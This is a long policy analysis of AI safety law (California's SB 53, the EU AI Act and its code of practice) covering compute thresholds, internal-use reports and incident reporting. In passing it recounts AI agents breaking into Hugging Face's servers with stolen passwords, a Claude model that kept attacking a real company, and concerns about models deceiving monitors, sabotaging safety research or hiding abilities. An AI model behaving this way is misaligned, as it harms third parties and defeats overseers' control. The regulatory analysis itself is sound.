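The Midas Project had made a different complaint seven months earlier, before the May framework existed. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, also for Fortune. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February, was the first OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. That framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

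OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. The company had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

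Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

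That last point is persuasive. If a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favor on the day it releases a model, the framework restrains the company only as much as the company wants. OpenAI would say that it only explained what it had always meant, and a statement in a model's safety report is at least public. But someone who read only the framework could not have found that explanation, and OpenAI could have revised the framework first.

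A court would have to approach the complaints differently. The February dispute was about when a safeguard became compulsory, so a judge could read the clause and then hear evidence about how autonomous the model was. In September nobody disputed that the cards lacked tiers, so a judge would have to decide whether OpenAI was required to include them, which depends on the statute as well as the framework.

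### Penalties and misleading statements

Only the attorney general can sue to collect a penalty under SB 53, so the Midas Project and members of the public cannot. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish a compliant document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited statement. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

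SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If the attorney general counted one violation per card, penalties for the three cards would be capped at $3 million. Counting one for each of the three categories with defined tiers in each card would raise the cap to $9 million. For any company large enough to be covered, a single maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue. Damage to a company's reputation, or the prospect of the attorney general going through its internal assessments, is probably a better deterrent.

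The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing "loss of control". The article connects the suit to those incidents and to the company's culture. It does not mention the system cards, so the suit as reported doesn't show what Bonta thinks about the tiers.

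The attorney general would find it hard to investigate the tiers from outside, because only OpenAI knows whether it assigned any. An employee could tell him, and SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to him what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act. Someone on that staff would probably know if the company had rated Astra for loss of control and withheld the result.

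A large frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it implements or complies with its framework. Such a statement is exempt only if it was reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest but careless one is not exempt. Smaller frontier developers are also barred from making such statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

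OpenAI's public confidence that it complies with SB 53 is almost certainly legally safe, because it is an opinion on a disputed question of law and OpenAI had reasons for it. The sentence in its framework about currently estimating loss-of-control risk is more open to legal challenge because it describes what the company does. If OpenAI was making no such estimate when it published the sentence, the statement was false, and OpenAI would have difficulty showing good faith about its own practice. No public evidence shows that this happened.

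The good-faith exception applies only to statements. A company that fails to publish a required result, or misreads its own framework and leaves out a safeguard, has no such defense. In the February dispute, OpenAI's sincere reading of the clause would not have protected it if a court had agreed with the Midas Project's reading. Its sincerity could still have lowered the penalty, which depends on severity.

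### Whether vague frameworks are safer

OpenAI is exposed to the September complaint because its framework lists three tiers for loss of control. A competitor could write, "We assess loss-of-control risk using methods appropriate to each model," and nobody could accuse it of leaving out a tier. Almost any test would fulfill that commitment, and almost any paragraph would count as a summary of the result. A lawyer comparing the two frameworks would recommend the competitor's wording.

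SB 53 limits this somewhat. A framework must describe how the company approaches defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and a company whose framework describes nothing could face the penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document." But no official approves frameworks in advance, and no court has decided how much description is enough.

The two complaints do not show that precision is always riskier. In February, OpenAI's trouble came from a clause that was specific enough to seem binding but too unclear to apply. A precise clause would have prevented the argument, whatever it required. A company can also withdraw a precise promise. If OpenAI decided in June that its loss-of-control tiers didn't work, it could have deleted them and published its reasons within 30 days. Readers would then have learned that the company had tried to rate this risk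 and could not.

New York's requirement that a framework be "in detail" will make the competitor's sentence harder to defend, and Illinois's auditors will be able to check whether a company carried out the assessments it described. Neither state will stop a company from committing to fewer assessments.

California's legislature could reduce that temptation by requiring every large developer to state in its transparency report a conclusion about each model for each of the three routes in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk (weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, and evading control), or to explain why it has reached none. OpenAI could have done this for Astra in a few lines by citing the model's Critical rating for cyberattacks and either giving a loss-of-control tier or saying that it had not assigned one.

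Under that rule, a company couldn't avoid the question by deleting a section of its framework, but it could still choose its own tests and scales. Some companies would write "no conclusion reached" every time. That would be a poor answer, but a regulator could see it at once, and the company would be prohibited from giving it falsely because it is a statement about catastrophic risk.

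## Models below the computing threshold and models used only inside the company

A duty to state a conclusion about each model would apply only to models the law covers, and only once their developer deploys them. SB 53 defines both limits fairly precisely. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less computing power than the law's threshold. Its charts also listed its most capable model among those available only to its own staff.

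### How SB 53 counts to 10^26

SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic in a chip. According to the statute's text in AGORA, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.

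Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model, which is too few to make it a frontier model. If the company then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning to improve the model's coding, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the finished product is a frontier model. If it instead makes two products from the original model, each with 1.5 × 10^25 operations of further training, it still uses 1.1 × 10^26 in all. But on the natural reading, each product's total is only 9.5 × 10^25, so the law covers neither.

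The list omits some kinds of computing that can matter a great deal. A company can train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and SB 53 doesn't mention the computing that went into the stronger model. The law also counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Two companies could run the same chips for the same number of days and end up on opposite sides of the threshold because they used different precisions.

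A developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more computing power than the threshold. A startup therefore doesn't become a frontier developer by downloading and fine-tuning someone else's frontier model.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably less. According to backslashN, his colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the counts include reinforcement learning and other later training. Anthropic was therefore counting in roughly the way SB 53 does.

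"Most" doesn't identify which models the law covers. Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are above the threshold, probably along with Opus 5.5, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it. He had earlier put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above it. If someone who regularly makes such estimates can place a whole family of models on the wrong side, a member of the public has little chance of working out which models are covered. Transparency reports don't have to give the number of operations, and a reader who finds no report for a model can't tell whether the company has broken the law or the model is exempt.

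At the August hearing on AI and cybersecurity, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it had been no secret that no company met the thresholds when SB 53 passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it yet. Outsiders could not have checked the first claim, because companies generally keep training figures confidential. Her doubt about compliance was slightly overstated, since OpenAI had by then published a framework that it identified as the one SB 53 requires.

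Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the same hearing that one of the models in the company's July incidents, which she didn't name, was "non frontier", according to the transcript from CalMatters. She asked whether the threshold should come down now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things. Of the three models involved, Nesov's guess would suggest she meant Claude Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had recognized as real. If he is right, SB 53 wouldn't have required Anthropic to report the attack even if it had injured someone.

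Some evidence suggests that smaller models behave worse. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, lists the scores for misaligned behavior in Anthropic's recent system cards, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan cautioned that models have also become better at noticing when someone is testing them, which makes the trend harder to interpret. The scores don't prove that small models are more dangerous, since a weaker model can do less damage when it misbehaves, but they are a reason not to assume that a model below the threshold needs no monitoring.

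### Which duties lapse below the threshold

Some duties in SB 53 apply to a company as a whole, and others apply to a particular model. A company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer, even if every model it releases afterwards is smaller. The table applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Duty | Model below the threshold, at a company that also has a frontier model | Model below the threshold, at a company that has never trained a frontier model |
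|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The company must have one, but it need not cover this model | None |
| Transparency report | None for this model | None |
| Incident report | "Encouraged, but not required" | None, and no encouragement either |
| Internal-use summary | None for this model | None |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Applies to the company, but mainly protects readers of statements about its frontier models | None |

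A company can voluntarily cover its smaller models in its framework. SB 53 requires the company to comply with that framework, so a promise to test every model it releases is arguably binding.

The definition of catastrophic risk also depends on the threshold, because it requires an incident "involving a frontier model". If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations helped somebody release a pathogen that killed a thousand people, the deaths would not be a critical safety incident. The legislature anticipated part of this problem, finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

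The Hugging Face breach raises the same question. McCandlish said that relying on the computing threshold alone had kept it outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If so, the debate over whether OpenAI's models had deceived the company was irrelevant. It would also explain why Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". But McCandlish works for a competitor and acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. The duty would have applied if even one of the models involved was a frontier model, because it covers incidents pertaining to "one or more" of a company's frontier models. OpenAI could settle this by stating which, if any, of the models in the breach exceeded 10^26 FLOPs.

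### Whether to lower the threshold

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers, according to the same IT之家 report. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. A company's request for a rule that would cover more of its own products deserves consideration, though a large company can also handle the paperwork more easily than a small one.

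David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects on behalf of those small companies. He said the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure weakens this comparison, because some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold.

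Sacks has a better argument about the future. In October he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. California's revenue test already addresses much of this problem. A startup above the threshold but below $500 million in revenue has to provide only a page of basic facts about each model and reports of critical safety incidents. A threshold of 10^25 would apply these requirements to more startups, but the burden is small.

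A lower threshold could also soon miss models it should cover. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that training methods discovered in 2026 do the same work with about a third of the computing. If so, a company could now match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold. Two more such improvements would lower the requirement to about 1.1 × 10^25. These are one commenter's estimates, but they suggest that cutting the threshold to a tenth might work for only a few years, and possibly much less.

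A threshold based on a single measure of capability could miss stronger models while catching weaker ones. Kaplan warned of this problem in an article responding to an OpenAI proposal to limit models by pretraining loss (how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined index of capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have caught GPT-4.5 before o3, which scored 149. IT之家 reports that Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

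SB 53 tells the Department of Technology that, when it recommends new definitions, it should prefer ones that are simple, that a developer can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. A developer can estimate computing power before training, because it has to budget for it, but the figure is hard for outsiders to verify. Outsiders can check test scores by testing a released model, but its developer can't know the scores before training.

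A definition of frontier models would cover more if it included both models that exceed a computing threshold and models that match their test scores. Companies would then have some incentive to do badly on the chosen tests, and outsiders could not run those tests on an unreleased model without permission. But these problems do not justify keeping a definition based on computing alone, which misses most of a leading developer's products.

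### "Deploy" and "substantially modified" in three cases

A transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Giving a third party access to use a model counts as deployment unless "the primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate it. The definition has no minimum number of users and doesn't mention the public, so a contract with one customer is enough.

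#### A limited preview

Previewing a model may or may not count as deployment, and the same model can be previewed in both ways at once. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to the public in June as Fable 5, with added safeguards. Guru testified that the UK's AI Security Institute had published an evaluation of the preview. Giving the institute access was not deployment. She also testified that about 50 organizations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software in the first month of Anthropic's Glasswing program. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a participant, said the company had scanned 130 of its products and found 26 vulnerabilities.

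Those organizations were using the technology to fix software, which was why they had access. If Mythos Preview was above the threshold, Anthropic therefore had to publish a transparency report by the day the first participant got access, not in June.

Many previews are harder to classify because customers both use a model and report its faults. Under the statute, classification depends on the developer's purpose in making the model available. Contracts would be good evidence of that purpose. A claim that partners are mainly evaluators is strong if they must follow a test plan and return their findings, but weak if they pay for access and may use the results in their business. Since the company writes the contracts, it has some control over how its previews are classified.

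#### A silent update

Suppose a company gives a released model more reinforcement learning, keeps the model's name and tells nobody. If the company is a large frontier developer, whether the change is substantial depends on the test in its own framework. A smaller frontier developer must also produce transparency reports, but it doesn't have to write a framework, so it isn't required to have a test.

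A company can change a model a great deal without repeating its original training run. According to IT之家, three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost identical pretraining loss, while their scores on the capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A framework that counts a model as substantially modified only when the company repeats the original training run could miss all of that improvement. A test based on scores would detect such changes better. For example, a company could commit to publishing a new report whenever an update raises a model's score on a dangerous-capability test by more than a stated amount.

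The company's test shouldn't matter when an update takes a model past the computing threshold. For example, a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations passes it if an update adds another 10^25. Because it was not a frontier model before, the updated version is a new frontier model, and a report is due however minor the company thinks the change is. Users couldn't tell that this had happened unless the company published the model's running total of operations.

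Changes outside the model are harder to classify. A company could switch off a safety filter, or let the model browse the internet for the first time, without changing the weights. Either step could raise the risk more than further training would. "Substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" most naturally describes a change to the model itself, so the company would have a good argument that no new report is due. A framework could define the phrase to include such changes, but no law requires it to.

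#### A model used only by staff

A model that only the company's staff use never triggers a transparency report, however capable it is. The charts Kaplan published include three such models, dated August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the most capable Claude model that customers could buy. A chart OpenAI published in November also included an unreleased model from that month.

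Some duties still apply to models used only inside the company. If an internal frontier model injures somebody after its developer loses control of it, the developer must report the incident, since that duty doesn't depend on deployment. The framework must also cover the decision to use a frontier model "extensively internally", but SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". A company with 5,000 engineers could let 200 of them run a model day and night as a research assistant and say in good faith that the use is limited.

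It can also be unclear who counts as an outsider. Read literally, a contractor who uses an unreleased model to write the company's code is a third party who has been given the model to use. SB 53 doesn't specify whether that is deployment, or whether a subsidiary is a third party. It defines "affiliate" but uses the term only to add up revenue. Most companies will probably treat contractors as staff, and an official would have little reason to object unless the arrangement looked like a way to serve customers without publishing a report.

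### The internal-use summary

For models it uses internally, a large frontier developer must give Cal OES only a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing.

The statute requires a summary of "any" assessment, so a company that makes five in a quarter must summarize all five, and a company that makes none doesn't have to report that. An official who receives nothing in October can check for a letter setting a longer schedule, but otherwise can't tell whether the company found no risk, didn't look for any, or forgot to file.

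The framework closes part of this gap because it must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the company must follow it. A company whose framework promises an assessment before staff get access to each new model will regularly produce summaries, but one that promises assessments "where warranted" may produce none. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a reporting duty applies only when a company has made a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, the company gains by making fewer or less rigorous ones.

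When there is an assessment, the summary can still be very thin. This one is 17 words long:

> We assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of our frontier models this quarter and found it acceptable.

The summary doesn't name a model or say when staff began using one, what they use it for, whether it can reach the internet, or which tests the company ran. SB 53 doesn't require any of these details. It also doesn't require a list of the frontier models in use, so Cal OES would not have learned through the statute that Anthropic's three internal models existed. Kaplan's charts revealed them, and Anthropic published those charts by choice. Cal OES's reporting page describes these filings as "periodic summaries of any assessments" and gives no further detail.

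Summaries can also come too late to be useful. Anthropic's charts show new internal models in August, September and November. An end-of-quarter summary could describe a model that the company had already replaced. With yearly summaries, which a company might well defend as reasonable, all three models could be out of date.

Cal OES is also limited in what it may do with the summaries. It must limit access to staff with a specific need to know and protect the summaries from unauthorized access. The passage that lets the office share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government doesn't mention internal-use summaries, and the yearly report covers only incidents.

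Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions hard to understand, because these assessments are among the most likely sources of information about national security. Federal officials would want to know if a summary described a model that had learned to deceive its monitors but had not caused a reportable incident. Snow described a narrower use to legislators. He expected the summaries to help the state spot risk patterns that "threat actors may seek to exploit", a phrase that refers more to human attackers than to models acting on their own.

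Keeping the filing confidential makes sense because details of where a model runs would help anyone who wanted to steal it. But since the filing is already confidential, the risk of theft doesn't justify letting it contain almost nothing.

### Reports on each model or on the whole company

Rules that require reports only when a company releases a particular kind of model don't cover models below the computing threshold or models used only inside the company. One alternative is to require companies to report on all their AI work at regular intervals.

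METR has argued for periodic reports because, as Arnold and Llerena summarize its case, they save time and remove an incentive to rush assessments before a release. When a report is due on release day, every extra week of testing delays a product that competitors may be about to match. A report due on a fixed date puts no such pressure on the testers. It can also cover models that the company never releases, which makes it more attractive as companies keep their most capable models internal for longer.

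The weakness of periodic reports is delay. If a report is due on March 31 and a company releases a much stronger model on April 2, customers may use the model for three months before anyone reads about its risks. Periodic reports are therefore a poor replacement for transparency reports on released models, because the public needs the facts on the first day. This objection is weaker for internal models, since the law does not currently require a report on any particular one.

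Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead wants federal law to require risk assessments more often, before each new training run and before internal use as well as before release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Companies could then no longer choose not to assess. But a new training run is hard to define. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both probably keep training the same model for long periods and release versions of it along the way. A company that does this might start very few new runs. The internal-use requirement is easier to apply, because someone has to give staff access and there is a record of when.

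Other proposals would choose which companies to cover and then consider everything those companies do. Sacks wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also list the choice of companies among the decisions California still has to make. Covering companies would end the arguments about whether Opus 4.7 used 9 × 10^25 operations or 11 × 10^25. It would also bring in large companies' small models and exempt most startups.

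A test based on company size also has gaps. SB 53 measures size by the previous year's revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no products could train the strongest model and not count as large. Spending on research or computing would be a better measure. Small companies' models can also cause harm. Guru told legislators that attackers now split an attack into simple steps, run those on less capable models with downloadable weights, and return to a frontier model to finish. A rule for the biggest companies would cover only the last part of that attack.

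Some facts concern a company as a whole, so a system card for a single model cannot report them properly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of a company's AI research is done by AI systems, how well the company oversees the actions of AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. When METR investigated Anthropic, it found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that including recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

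The same investigation illustrates the limits of company-wide reporting. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration and some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Totals and averages can conceal as much as a redaction. A company could truthfully report that it monitors 99% of its agents' actions even if all the unmonitored actions came from its most capable research model.

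Arnold and Llerena would require minimum contents and let an agency revise them by rule. They would also let companies anonymize and aggregate some reports, so that nobody is punished for looking for problems. The second proposal could undermine the first, because an official can't connect a warning in one quarter with an incident in the next if a company combines its models into one anonymous total. Protecting companies from penalties for what they find and report would encourage them to look just as well, and officials would still know which model was involved.

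The most useful addition to SB 53 would probably be a requirement that large frontier developers list, every three months, each model their staff had begun to use. The list would give the date, the number of training operations, whether the model could reach the internet, and whether the company had assessed its risks. To keep the list short, developers could omit models that are clearly weaker than ones already released. A company could list a model without having assessed its risks, but it would have to say so. Anthropic's list of internal models from August to November would have had three entries.

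Companies would object that the figures are commercially sensitive. McCandlish accepted that publishing even Anthropic's general statement about computing power put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and a row for each model would reveal more. Filing the list confidentially would address most of this concern, provided Cal OES kept its files secure.

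## The European Union's rules on serious incidents and model reports

California's statute specifies what an incident report must contain and gives Cal OES little room to add to it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "relevant information" about serious incidents but doesn't define that phrase. A voluntary code of practice lists what to report, and its list is far longer than California's four items. It is hard to tell how much of that list the law obliges a company to follow.

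### From the Act to the Code

The Act's definition of a serious incident is point 49 of the European Commission's *Article 3*. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
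- serious harm to property or the environment

None of these has a numerical threshold. The $900 million autonomous attack that falls outside California's harm categories would clearly be a serious incident in the EU. California is stricter about injuries because it counts any bodily injury from a loss of control. The EU definition requires serious harm to health, so the warehouse worker's broken wrist might not qualify.

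Article 55 places the duty to report on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them" to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". The duty can therefore cover models below California's higher computing threshold.

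A separate duty, in Article 73, covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that duty expressly excludes general-purpose models. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so for companies like OpenAI, Article 55 matters most for now.

Independent experts appointed by the Commission worked out what "relevant information" should mean. Their *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. The seventh covers reports on individual models, and the ninth covers serious incidents. The full text is also online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

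### What the Code asks for after an incident

The Code lists nine items as a minimum, and the table applies them to the Hugging Face breach. The table uses facts already public, along with two details of the attack route. The flaw was in a proxy that stored software packages for the test machines, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, and the models also used stolen passwords, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026).

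| Item in the Code | Due | What it would cover for Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | First report | July 9 to July 13 |
| Harm, and the victim or affected group | First report | A break-in to Hugging Face's live systems |
| Chain of events | First report | Flawed proxy, open internet, stolen passwords, Hugging Face's servers |
| Model involved | First report | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model |
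| Material showing the model's involvement | First report | Logs of the agents' actions |
| The company's response | First report | Tests halted, test environment redesigned, outside firms hired |
| Recommended action for the authorities | First report | Perhaps a warning to other users of the flawed software |
| Root cause, with the model's inputs and outputs and any failed safeguards | Final report at the latest | The prompts, the disabled cyber filters, the agents' message board |
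| Patterns seen in monitoring, such as near misses | Final report at the latest | Similar behavior by agents in the weeks before |

The 25-word report on the conveyor belt would not meet these requirements, because it doesn't identify a victim, chain of events, model or response. A company that doesn't yet have some of the information must say so in the report. Companies report to the best of their knowledge, and the Code requires less detail for less severe incidents.

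The list omits two useful facts. The Code does not require the company to state when it first learned that its model was involved, although every deadline runs from that moment, so an official would have to ask separately to find out whether a report was late. It also does not specifically require the company to state whether it has warned the victim.

In November 2025 the Commission published a form based on the list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal noticed that the form had no clear field for whether a report was initial, intermediate or final, although reporting is done in stages.

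The deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| What the model led to | First report due within | Is this harm in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | Not by name |
| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Yes |

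A company must report once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so a slow investigation is a weaker excuse for late reporting than under California's wording. The Code allows exceptions to the deadlines in exceptional circumstances, which it does not define.

Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A company could delay its final report by claiming it was still working on those measures, but it would have to keep sending updates at least every four weeks.

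The Code lets a company include several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the first. It also asks companies to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and to tell outsiders how to report them. These steps would help with harms that somebody has noticed, but they would have done little for the Philadelphia police tip, which sat in a spam filter.

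### Would the Hugging Face breach count?

Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, so the breach did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, even if that term covers a company that hosts AI models. The breach may count as harm to property, since the agents entered another firm's servers and the firm had to pay for the cleanup. But Arnold and Llerena described the financial harm as limited, and it would be hard to call it serious.

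The fundamental-rights category is the closest fit. EU data-protection law exists partly to protect fundamental rights, and an agent that reads people's personal data without permission may well cause a breach of that law. OpenAI found no evidence that its agents had reached Hugging Face's customers' data "on a broad scale", which doesn't rule out access on a smaller scale. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. If those rows described people, the argument would be stronger for that case than for OpenAI's.

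On the Act's definition alone, then, OpenAI probably did not owe a report, though the answer depends on what data the agents saw.

The Code suggests the opposite because it names cyberattacks. For these, OpenAI had five days to file an initial report after learning that its models were involved. It publicly disclosed their involvement on July 21, so the report was due by July 26 at the latest. If OpenAI had treated the incident as resolved when it published its fuller account in late August, the final report would have been due in late October.

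However, the Code's glossary provides that the Act's definitions prevail for terms the two share, including "serious incident". The better reading is therefore that a company owes a report only if a cyberattack causes one of the Act's four harms, and that the cyber category only shortens the deadline from 15 days to 5. This leaves a gap that the drafters may not have intended, because a serious break-in without a proven loss would not be reportable even though the Code lists cyberattacks by name.

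In practice, OpenAI didn't rely on that argument. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to officials on July 31, both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. The officials described private briefings and said more information was coming. They did not say whether either company had filed a formal report with the seven items the Code requires first.

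#### Models still in testing

The Act may not have applied to the test, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* interprets this exclusion and Article 2(8) together as leaving unreleased models outside the law.

A Commission official disagreed in part. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Act's preamble gives this view some support, since ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115* refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". The Code also covers development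 before a model goes on sale.

A recital helps to interpret a law but can't override its articles. The exclusion depends on what a company uses a model for before putting it on the market, not on whether the model later causes trouble in Europe. The skeptics have the better argument about OpenAI's research model.

The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, the day the recorded hacking began. If Sol was on sale in Europe by then, it was no longer a model awaiting release. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a special version with the safety filters off. But the Code's glossary generally counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. Otherwise, a company could escape the law by removing a model's safeguards.

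### The report on each model

A company that follows the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The company cannot redact the report unless a national security law requires it to. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the company must, without delay, send an interim version that explains why it considers the risks acceptable.

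The contents go well beyond SB 53's "summaries". They include:

- how the company has used the model, including to develop or test other models
- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would stop being valid
- estimates of each systemic risk and all relevant test results
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
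- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

The random samples are the most valuable item for a regulator, because it is harder for a company to describe a test in flattering terms when an official has some of the model's actual answers.

OpenAI's disputed public system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not give a loss-of-control risk estimate, but the AI Office should have one if OpenAI is following the Code. In that case, EU officials could answer the Midas Project's question, while California officials could not.

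Ordinary readers are worse off under the EU's Code than under SB 53. The Code requires a company to publish a summarized Model Report, with sensitive material removed, only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and the company initially decides whether that condition is met. SB 53 requires much less detail but requires it in public for every new frontier model.

#### When a company must update its report

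A company must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power when the model runs, a change in how people use it, and better methods of testing. Letting a model browse the internet for the first time could therefore require an update, although it probably isn't a "substantial modification" under California's law. If a company deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish any required update before releasing the change.

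A company must update the model reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed, if a stronger model will replace it within a month, or if the model is as safe as one already judged safe. Each updated report needs a version number and a log of what changed and why, and the company must give the AI Office access to it within five business days.

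Incidents can also make an update necessary, and here the Code includes near misses, when a serious incident could have happened but did not. The argument over whether the Hugging Face breach was a serious incident therefore matters less. Even if it was not, it was surely a near miss, and OpenAI would have had to consider whether its case for GPT-5.6 still held. The Code requires this only within "a reasonable amount of time", so the AI Office could wait a long time to learn the answer.

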